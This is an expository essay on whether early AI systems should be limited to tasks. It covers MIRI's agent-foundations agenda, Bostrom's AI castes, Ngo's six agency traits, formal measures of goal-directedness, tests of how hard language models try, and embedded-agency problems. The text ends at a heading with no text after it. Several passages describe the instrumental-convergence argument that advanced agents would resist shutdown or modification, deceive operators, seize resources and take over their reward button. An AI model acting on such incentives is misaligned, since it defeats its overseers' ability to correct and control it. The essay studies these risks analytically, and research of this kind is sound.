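# Understanding Agency Before Building It: Whether Early AI Systems Should Be Limited to Tasks

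## Where the claim comes from and the ideas it uses

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them. In the theoretical part of the field, researchers ask what reasoning, planning and deciding are, in terms general enough to apply to a machine far more capable than any person. They usually call this work "agent foundations", which suggests that they are laying the foundations for an agent, a system that chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that introduced the name, thought a different one might have been better.

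Bensinger said so in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much alignment research first appears. A user had asked for other approaches to understanding agency, since MIRI had apparently given up on its own. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) had prompted the question. In it, Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that a project from 2017 had "largely failed". The update came out on 21 December 2020, so the exchange dates from the last days of that year or soon after. Bensinger answered that the failed project was separate from MIRI's work on agent foundations, which was continuing.

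He then added, almost in passing, that "agency foundations" might have been the better term. People almost certainly do not want the first AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad cognitive ability at or above the human level) to be agentic in every sense. They do want a fundamental understanding of the components of agency, which he listed as good reasoning, planning, self-modelling and optimisation. The idea, as he put it, is to understand how agency works without building a "non-task-directed, open-ended optimizer", at least until people have had a lot of practice with more limited systems that are easier to align.

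Bensinger's whole claim is a couple of sentences in a forum thread, with no argument. The wording is still fairly careful. "In every sense" allows for first systems that are agents in some senses. "Until" makes this a claim about the order in which to build things, so Bensinger did not rule out building open-ended systems later.

### How the research got its name

In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the agenda that Bensinger had in mind under its original title, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The paper, now called *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), organised the work around three questions. How can designers create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they specify beneficial goals formally? How can they make sure that the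 agent helps them to correct it, given that the first version will contain mistakes?

Most of the research they thought was tractable fell under the first question, which they titled "highly reliable agent designs". It covers the theory of how an idealised reasoner should model a world that contains it, make decisions, cope with limits on what it can deduce, and reason about systems smarter than itself.

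Soares and Fallenstein wanted researchers to concentrate on the understanding needed for a *minimal* reliable system with general intelligence, because people could hand over much of the later work to early systems that they had good enough reason to trust. This aim is more modest than the paper's headings might suggest, since they could give the impression that MIRI wanted to build such a system.

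The word "agent" entered the title in 2016, mostly to distinguish two research agendas on aligning advanced AI. That May, MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, which was to occupy half of its team for at least a year and started from a narrower question: what if techniques like present-day machine learning succeed in creating AGI? *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set it out in full in July. MIRI gave the older agenda its present title to show how the two differed, according to its *New paper* (2016). The newer agenda was meant to help most if advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends fairly directly from current machine learning. The older one is not based on any assumption about when or how advanced AI arrives. Bensinger remembered a further reason for the title, which was that some people (he thought the computer scientist Stuart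 Russell was one) found "agent foundations" a better description of the kind of work MIRI did.

So the label marked a difference over machine learning, not over whether to build agents. It was an unlucky choice, though, because MIRI aimed much of the new agenda at task-directed AI, a capable system that carries out instructed tasks of limited scope. A newcomer who sees one agenda about agents and another about limited systems will naturally assume that the people behind the first wanted to build agents. Worse, the label has outlasted the agenda it was meant to contrast with, if Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, is right that MIRI cancelled that agenda after Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left.

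By the time of his comment, Bensinger used the term for two overlapping bodies of work. One was anything along the lines of the 2014 agenda, and the other was a later set of questions, called "Embedded Agency", about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. The user who asked the question had meant any research into how agency works, which is broader.

Others dislike the name for a deeper reason. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* argues for "Foundations of Intelligent Systems" instead, on the grounds that agents may not be the artefacts that shape humanity's long-term future. Bensinger did not express this doubt and was concerned with what to build and when. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, use "agency foundations" for a different subject, research on how to preserve the agency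 of people who interact with AI systems.

### Alignment, optimisers and subgoals

MIRI illustrated what alignment researchers worry about with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and might consider cooking the cat. The robot works properly and follows its instructions, but they cover only dinner because nobody thinks to mention the cat. More generally, the alignment problem is how to get a capable system to pursue what people want, including the large part that they never spell out. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They think good behaviour in tests is not enough, and that the designers should also understand *why* their confidence in the system is justified.

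Tests might mislead because of optimisers, which are processes that search among options for those that score high on some criterion. A car's route planner, for example, compares many routes and returns the one with the shortest travel time. An optimiser doesn't need a mind to produce results that surprise people. Soares and Fallenstein retell a case from 2002 in which a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds candidate designs by variation and selection) had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a crude radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The real room gave the search options that its designers had not thought of, and it could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

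The route planner stops when it has found a route. An *open-ended* optimiser can always get a result it ranks higher by using more effort and resources. For example, a program with the goal of making as much money as possible has no amount at which it would stop.

Much of the theory starts from a cleaner idealisation, the expected-utility maximiser. This is an agent that gives every possible outcome a score (its utility), weights each score by the probability of that outcome if it takes a given action, adds the results up, and picks the action with the highest total:

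EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Staying dry with free hands scores 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella scores 8, and getting soaked scores 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives 8 whatever the weather, so the maximiser takes it. If the chance of rain drops to 10%, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so the maximiser leaves it.

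A satisficer uses the same numbers but accepts any plan whose expected score passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 6 and a 30% chance of rain, it could take the umbrella or leave it. It would have no reason to look for a third plan better than both, whereas the maximiser always would. MIRI drew on this contrast in 2016 when it described task-directed AI as "satisficing but not maximizing".

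An agent also seeks instrumental subgoals, which are things that help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a deep urge to file one, but people do it because not filing leads to trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same subgoals.

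Self-preservation is the standard example. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make that goal more likely to be achieved if it still exists later. So it has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own survival. A similar argument applies to resources. Soares and Fallenstein write that nearly all goals can be better met with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have incentives to take resources that people are using, to deceive its operators and to resist their attempts to change it.

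The argument about survival depends heavily on its first premise. A goal that ends at six this evening gives an agent no reason to be around at midnight. Proponents of limited systems hope to make use of this. The argument also concerns reasons, not urges, which is why Bostrom avoids the word "drive". A system can act to prevent being switched off without feeling anything about it.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

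In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible advanced AI systems into what he called castes. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the main ones in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group.

An oracle only answers questions. Bostrom's example is a pocket calculator, which is better than any human within its tiny domain and does nothing except return results. He left open whether a general oracle would be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering.

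A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. One member of the reading group suggested industrial robots and satellite navigation as present-day examples.

A sovereign is an AI that acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. The definition covers more ordinary cases than the word suggests. Grace points out that an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would still be a sovereign, and so would her readers if they were artificial.

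The borders are not sharp, and Bostrom himself thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one. The same member of the reading group classed self-driving cars as sovereigns, although a car that drives to a given address and then waits for another looks much like a genie. Bostrom also held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people try to keep control rather than in what they could ultimately do. Grace suggests comparing them on two scales, how far the system acts on a set of preferences and how much ongoing say humans have in what it does. Even the ranking by safety is less obvious than it looks, because a genie that obeys one person is only as safe as that person.

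Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, adopted the typology on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* equates task-directed AGI with Bostrom's genie, which follows a series of orders from people, each of limited scope. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes the autonomous kind, which neither needs nor accepts further direction, as the hardest class of safe AI to build. The article gives one advantage of this kind, which is that it poses the least "moral hazard", the temptation for users to misuse the system's power.

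Yudkowsky's advice on how to use these categories is similar to Bensinger's remark. He thought sovereigns might be impossibly hard to build in practice, but he still wanted people to think about them first, before building a more limited system. People who start from the limited system may drop important problems too early. If they start from the sovereign, they are more likely to end up with a full list of problems, and can then check which ones are easier for a system that only does tasks.

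### The claim in four propositions

Bensinger's remark runs together several things that could be true or false separately:

1. Agency has separable components. Planning, self-modelling, caring about distant outcomes and so on are different things, and a system can have more of one without more of the rest.
2. Researchers can study these components without building a full agent.
3. A system can lack some of them and still be useful, including at tasks that demand great capability.
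4. Limited systems are the better ones to build first.

The first proposition is plausible for simple machines, since a route planner can plan without a model of itself. It is harder to say whether the proposition holds for very capable machines. If the components can't be separated above some level of ability, the third proposition also fails, and there is no limited AGI to build first. The second proposition is less vulnerable to this objection, because mathematicians could study an ideal agent on paper even if its parts could not be separated in practice.

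Unlike the others, the fourth claim compares strategies. Someone could accept all the others and still reject it, for instance because they think limited systems would lose out to unrestricted ones, or that practice with a system that lacks some part of agency teaches little about a system that has it. Bensinger gave no measure of how much practice would be enough.

People in the same circles often go further and argue that AI development should wait for the theory. *We are confused about agency*, a critical look at the culture around agent foundations, describes the phrase in its title as a way of showing membership in the group, usually used to argue for such a delay. The four propositions don't require a delay. Bensinger asked for understanding and for practice with limited systems, and he did not say that the understanding has to be complete before the practice can start.

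## What makes a system agentic

Whether agency can be separated into components depends on what the components are. Bensinger named reasoning, planning, self-modelling and optimisation, but he didn't define them. Other researchers have drawn up more careful lists. Others treat agency as one property and look for a test to identify the systems that have it.

### Ngo's six traits

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, asks what it would take for an AI to have a goal of its own. He distinguishes such a goal from the objective that designers, or evolution, selected a system to do well at. Insects live in complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they don't need to understand what a colony is for. Ngo thought that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, was probably also good at winning without understanding what winning was.

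A system with a goal of its own, he suggests, applies six further abilities on top of general intelligence:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A system without this trait could have a sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the system itself and its outputs. Ngo thought an advanced language model or physics model might be like this.
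- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A system that lacks this trait may consider only plans of one restricted type, such as which part of a question to work out next.
- Consequentialism: it decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes. People are only partly consequentialist, since they often keep to rules about which actions are acceptable. An AI could do the same.
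- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future. Without this trait, a system cares only about small-scale events and may ignore the long-term effects of what it does.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the one plan it judges best. People lack coherence when they are in two minds or keep changing their goals, and a group of AI systems lacks it when the members want different things.
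- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. An inflexible system carries on with its routine after the routine has stopped making sense.

Ngo doesn't claim that the list is precise or complete. His main point is that a system can score very high on some traits and very low on others, so there are many ways to be less than fully agentic. For instance, a question-answering system could be an agent that lacks either planning or consequentialism.

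### The power to act

All six traits concern how a system thinks and what it cares about, so a system could have all of them and still be unable to act. That is a strange result for a definition of agency. Two other ways of dividing agency into parts include the ability to act.

One account of agency divides it into four parts: goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act in the world), situational awareness (understanding of the world relevant to the goals) and planning capacity (the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given the other three). This division is attractive because different parties already supply different parts in ordinary life. A driver who follows a navigation app supplies the goal and turns the wheel, while the app supplies the plan. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, because she is trying to do what the patient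 would have wanted.

Such examples show that the parts of agency can be in different places, but they are weaker evidence that engineers could leave one part out of a very capable AI. A good agent makes plans to find out more about its situation, so its planning and awareness are likely to develop together. Human advisers also have goals of their own, which is why people worry about conflicts of interest. It may be hard to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goals.

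Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use only three "pillars of agency": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change the world. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who they say has no affordances, however intelligent. This is a slight exaggeration, since many such patients can communicate by moving their eyes, and Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still act through the people who talk to it. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

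Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, is not goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if the designers give one category twice the weight of the others. This definition is easy to meet, and it would be odd to call such a classifier an agent for that alone. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that have all three pillars.

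The division also applies to language models. A model trained only to reproduce the statistics of human text is not goal-directed, but later training to follow instructions typically makes it goal-directed. Even the raw model can serve as part of an agent, with no change to the network itself, if a surrounding program writes a goal into its input at every step and carries out the actions the model outputs.

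All three divisions separate a system's goals from how well it thinks. Ngo's treats the scale and coherence of those goals as separate components, while the other two treat goals as a single component. Situational awareness is a component in the four-part division, whereas Bengio and colleagues think it often emerges when all three of their pillars are present. If they are right, a designer who wants to leave it out would have to weaken one of the pillars that produce it.

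### Agency as one property

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used prediction as the test of agency instead of a list of parts. Under what he called the intentional stance, people are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps them predict its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer does better by asking what a player who wanted to win would do than by working through the program line by line, so the computer is an agent for the purpose of predicting its moves.

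This has the great advantage that nobody needs to look inside the system, but Ngo thought it was a poor guide to advanced AI. The stance works when the observer already has a fair idea of which goals the system is likely to have, and people have no such experience with enormous neural networks. He also objected that it doesn't account for systems that pursue a goal badly. He thought the theory of expected-utility maximisers was no better, because practically any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. His six traits therefore describe how a system thinks.

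In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) still treat agency as one property, but they test for it by experiment instead of by prediction. They propose that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water optimally, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

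In their worked example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left.

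Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is in the right-hand square only 10% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start to head left. If the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for, it should also change direction. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can use the results of such experiments to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions are for.

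The test has some surprising results. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes the test. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by trial and error, because the program's behaviour is fixed after training. They consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Ngo's ants are a good example of such agents.

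Kenton and colleagues' test is compatible with the lists of components. It identifies something like a mixture of Ngo's consequentialism and flexibility, and a mouse can pass it with almost no self-awareness and no long-term goals. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Ngo means agents in a much stronger sense. Someone can use their test to decide whether a system is an agent at all, and Ngo's traits to describe what kind of agent it is.

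### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's idea, called "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts from a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each average score that it is possible to achieve, the observer works out the most random way of behaving that achieves exactly this score. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids any assumption beyond the score.) This produces a family of model agents, from one that acts at random to one that is perfectly competent. The observer then picks the member of the family that best predicts the real system, and subtracts the accuracy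 of a random guess:

MEG = max over model agents m of E[ sum over decisions of ( log m(choice, given the situation) − log(1 / number of options) ) ]

E stands for the average over the situations that the real system meets and the choices it makes in them.

MacDermott and colleagues also illustrate their idea with a mouse, this time without ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see where it is. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Each model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

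e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β stands for competence. A β of 0 gives a mouse that moves at random, and a higher β gives one that finds the cheese more often.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model that fits it best does the same, and has β = log 2. The average log probability this model assigns to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50 (using natural logarithms). For a coin toss, the average is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

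A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0. It is predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because avoiding the cheese every time takes as much consistency as finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can put a minus sign in front of the score.

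MEG meets some of Ngo's objections to the intentional stance. It allows for incompetence, since its family of models includes clumsy mice. The observer doesn't need to know the goal in advance, because MEG can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. But the observer must choose which outcomes the goal could be about, or the measure becomes trivial. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative. If the observer omits the outcome that the system's behavior is actually directed at, the score will be misleadingly low.

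In one of their tests, an agent had to cross a small grid and reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four along each of two edges and measured the best possible agent at each size. Its score for the official goal fell as the goal got easier. This makes sense because many ways of behaving do well at an easy task, so success is weak evidence that the agent was trying. It also makes it harder to check that a system has only modest goals, since a low score may just mean that the task was easy.

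A theorem in the paper is more encouraging. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through certain earlier events, it must look at least as goal-directed towards those events as towards the outcome. If an agent must act through tomorrow's events to reach a goal for next week, an observer can therefore find evidence of that goal tomorrow.

### How hard language models try

A mouse that misses the cheese may be unmotivated, or it may have a bad leg. MEG doesn't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to, by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use the capabilities one has for the goal one has been given:

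GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if that was not very well, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It didn't know the blocks' heights but could measure them as often as it liked, with a typical error of about 10%. To find out how well a model could measure, they gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors as large as the model's in that task and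 stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

For example, suppose a model has to pick two blocks out of four, and two picked at random add up to 15 centimetres on average. If the model fully used its measuring skill, its two blocks would add up to 16.8 centimetres, but they actually add up to 16.2. Its goal-directedness score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

The other tasks were harder. In one, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the next, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of the environment's replies. The last task was the same, except that the model wasn't given the heights. The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, for each number of blocks.

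Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and three readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block in the experiment. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers.

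GPT-4 and GPT-4o also showed a gap between capability and goal-directedness. They were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers when this was their only task, but did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks. In a further test, a tower of up to 15 blocks was knocked over to see whether the model would start again. The ranking was similar, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

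One possible explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation.

This is decent evidence that ability and effort are separable in language models, at least in a five-block environment. It is less clear that the models lacked drive. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures once may be pursuing that goal instead. The results are also old by the standards of the field. Everitt and colleagues had to exclude the "thinking" models of the time, which reason at length before they answer, because they kept making up the environment's replies. Most agents in late 2026 are descended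 from thinking models.

### Five systems and the full agent

The table applies Ngo's traits to five systems and to the AGI described in the traditional arguments. Ngo assessed only the route planner and the traditional AGI. The other rows apply his definitions to the way such systems usually work, and the two rows on language models are open to dispute.

| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
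|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None | None | None | Trivial | Very slight |
| Chess engine | None | High, within chess | High, within chess | None beyond the game | High | High, within chess |
| Route planner | None or slight | Slight | Limited | None or slight | Slight | Slight |
| Language model that only answers questions | Partial | Partial | Low | Low or unclear | Varies with the prompt | Some |
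| Coding agent of 2026 | Partial | High | Considerable | Mostly the current job | Considerable within a job | High |
| AGI of the traditional arguments | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

The thermostat scores almost nothing here, but the other definitions give different results. The intentional stance works very well, since anyone who assumes that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees can predict when it will switch on. Under MEG, a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one is mathematically the same as the mouse that always finds the cheese, so it gets the same perfect score of 0.69 per decision. Only the test of Kenton and colleagues separates the thermostat from a mouse that can learn.

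A chess engine that searches through future positions has four of the six traits to a high degree and is harmless. It compares thousands of lines of play, judges them by where they lead, and searches again after every move by its opponent. But its search covers only chess positions, so it never looks for ways to stop someone from unplugging the computer.

According to Ngo, a route planner is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it redirects drivers when traffic builds up. It also partly passes the test of Kenton and colleagues, because a closed road changes the route it recommends. But if drivers began to do the opposite of its directions, it would not adapt, unlike the mouse on the slippery ice.

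Language models that only answer questions are harder to classify. Chatbots readily describe themselves as language models, which counts against Ngo's suggestion that a language model might have no concept of itself. It is unclear whether they understand that their answers affect the world. They can also write a long plan on request without carrying out any of it, so "partial" is probably the best entry for them in the table.

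A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Given a fault to repair, it forms a plan, makes changes, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries something else. It differs from the question-answering model mostly in its affordances, which the table has no column for, although developers also train models for this kind of work. The coding agent passes the test of Kenton and colleagues more convincingly than the learning programs they had in mind, because if a command stops working as expected, the agent can detect this from the output and change its approach mid-task, without retraining.

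### Matters of degree, and where the danger lies

If the traits are matters of degree, as both Ngo and Bengio and colleagues hold, then "agentic in every sense" could mean having some of every trait, or having a great deal of every trait, like the AGI in the last row. On the first reading, a good coding agent arguably qualifies already, and Bensinger's advice has come too late. The second reading fits his remark better, because he contrasted such a system with limited ones and was not asking for systems with no planning or self-modelling. But it leaves the threshold vague, because nobody has shown how much of each trait is too much.

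Some of these traits are more worrying than others. Ngo argues that instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are dangerous only in a system whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from them, and which pursues those subgoals even when this leads to extreme outcomes. He therefore singles out scale as crucial for AIs that act in the real world. The example of the chess engine supports his view, since it has most of the other traits to a high degree but lacks scale.

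Ngo doubts that an AI system's scale will stay low just because developers train it on jobs much smaller and shorter than the ones they ultimately care about. Humans evolved in small groups with no selection for caring about distant centuries, yet some now try to influence the whole world for generations. Developers will also want AI systems that can run a company, which requires caring about consequences years ahead.

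A low-scale system that ignores the distant future won't scheme about it, but it also won't notice if its work causes harm there. A small goal can also lead to a large plan. A system that has to settle one mathematical conjecture could in principle find a use for every computer on Earth. Much therefore depends on how the system plans, particularly on whether its search ever includes options like taking over other people's computers.

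Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars of agency to cause the catastrophes they describe, so removing any one of them would prevent most forms of loss of control. They would still restrict two of them, goal-directedness and affordances, in the non-agentic system they propose, because they think agency comes in degrees and safety measures should overlap.

A system can be less goal-directed without being lazy. Everitt and colleagues point out that much of ordinary ethics depends on pursuing goals only partially. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that could make more money through fraud but refuses to would score lower on their measure of goal-directedness if fraud counted among its capabilities. A developer who trained an agent for a perfect score might therefore remove ethical restraint worth keeping.

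The content of a system's goal matters, as well as how single-mindedly the system pursues it. Ngo allows that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never seek power. An AI whose goal was power for its own sake could be dangerous even if it had few of the six traits. AIs might also gain power without seeking it, because people give it to them. Ngo's example is a program that trades stocks very well without understanding how its trades affect society. Making such a program less agentic would not help, because it is hardly an agent.

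## Studying agency without building an agent

Bensinger's advice assumes that researchers can study reasoning, planning and self-modelling without building a full agent. They do this mostly with mathematics. They take a formal definition of an ideal agent, look for situations where it gives absurd answers or none at all, and try to work out what the definition is missing.

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate and that fits its observations so far. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the weight AIXI gives that world. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it specifies exactly how an agent separate from its world should act.

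### Agents that are part of their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a very clever man playing a video game. Alexei affects the game only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. The other character, Emmy, has none of these advantages. She is inside the world she is trying to change, smaller than it, and made of the same sort of parts. Demski and Garrabrant, who were both at MIRI, feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide the difficulty into four problems that overlap a good deal.

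Decision theory is about how Emmy should choose. She has to compare what would happen if she took different actions, but if she knows herself well, she may be able to work out which action she will take. The other actions are then impossible, and it isn't clear what "would" happen if she took one. The usual formula for expected utility uses the probability of an outcome given an action, which is zero divided by zero when the action has probability zero.

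Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a program that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program looks for a proof that taking the five would get it more than taking the ten. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five, even though no such proof should exist.

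The problem comes from the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". Suppose this sentence were provable. The program would find the proof and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that when a formal system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the sentence. The proof therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the five.

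Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real AI systems to make this mistake. They use the example because people easily choose the ten, yet nobody can say formally what they are doing right. An obvious remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random so that it learns from experience what each action leads to, but this can also mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once at random may get away with it because nobody could have predicted it, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character won't hire a guard who is disposed to steal.

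The problem could matter for a limited system if its designer wants it to compare each plan with what would happen if it did nothing. When the system already knows that it will act, doing nothing is one of these impossible cases, and a bad theory of such cases could give the system an absurd baseline.

The second problem is how Emmy can model a world that is bigger than she is. Standard probabilistic reasoning starts from a list of complete hypotheses, one of which is true, and crosses off those the evidence refutes. Emmy can't store even one complete hypothesis. Her model also has to include her, and it can change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate.

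If none of the hypotheses a reasoner like AIXI considers is true, it will still predict almost as well as the best of them. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may be badly wrong about what causes what. The designer of a limited system might deliberately leave things out of its world-model, such as the system itself or the people who can switch it off. A good theory would let the designer predict what mistakes such a gap would cause and whether the system would eventually fill it.

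Robust delegation, the third problem, is about trusting something smarter than oneself. It arises when people build an AI, and also when an agent relies on its better-informed future self. A driver visiting a new city, for example, plans the route but not every step, and trusts herself to manage the rest when she gets there. Formalizing an agent that does this is surprisingly hard. If the agent trusts its future self because it trusts its own proofs, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. An agent that trusts its future self for no reason may put a task off forever, because it can always do it later. Researchers have found ways to avoid both problems, but only for restricted kinds of decision-maker, such as satisficers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build limited systems first.

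Delegation also means giving the successor a goal, and any goal that people manage to write down is only a stand-in for what they want. Goodhart's law holds that such a stand-in tends to stop working once someone optimises for it. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens, and list them roughly in the order in which they appear as optimisation gets stronger:

- Regressional: the stand-in is only loosely related to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a worse team than the general trend suggests.
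- Causal: changing the stand-in doesn't change the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- Extremal: the stand-in works for ordinary options but breaks down for extreme ones.
- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the stand-in.

This gives designers a reason to prefer systems that optimise less hard. It also means that tests may miss the last two while a system is still weak.

An agent may even try to control the source of its score. If AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button, its best plan is to take over the button. In 2011 Daniel Dewey suggested an agent that uses its present scoring rule to judge the outcomes it predicts, including those in which it has tampered with the rule, so that it would judge tampering to be a bad plan. Demski and Garrabrant are impressed that this change removes the problem after so many others fail, although somebody still has to write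 a good scoring rule.

The last problem is subsystem alignment, or keeping Emmy's own parts from working against her. A system that builds houses might assign the stairs to a part whose only goal is to build stairs. Dividing the work is only useful if the part has a narrower goal than the whole, but that goal can conflict with the wider one. Demski and Garrabrant think this may be manageable when people design every part. It is much harder when the parts come from a search that nobody supervises in detail, which is how developers make modern AI. A designer who limits the whole system therefore needs to know whether something inside it lacks the same limits.

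### Optimisers that nobody asked for

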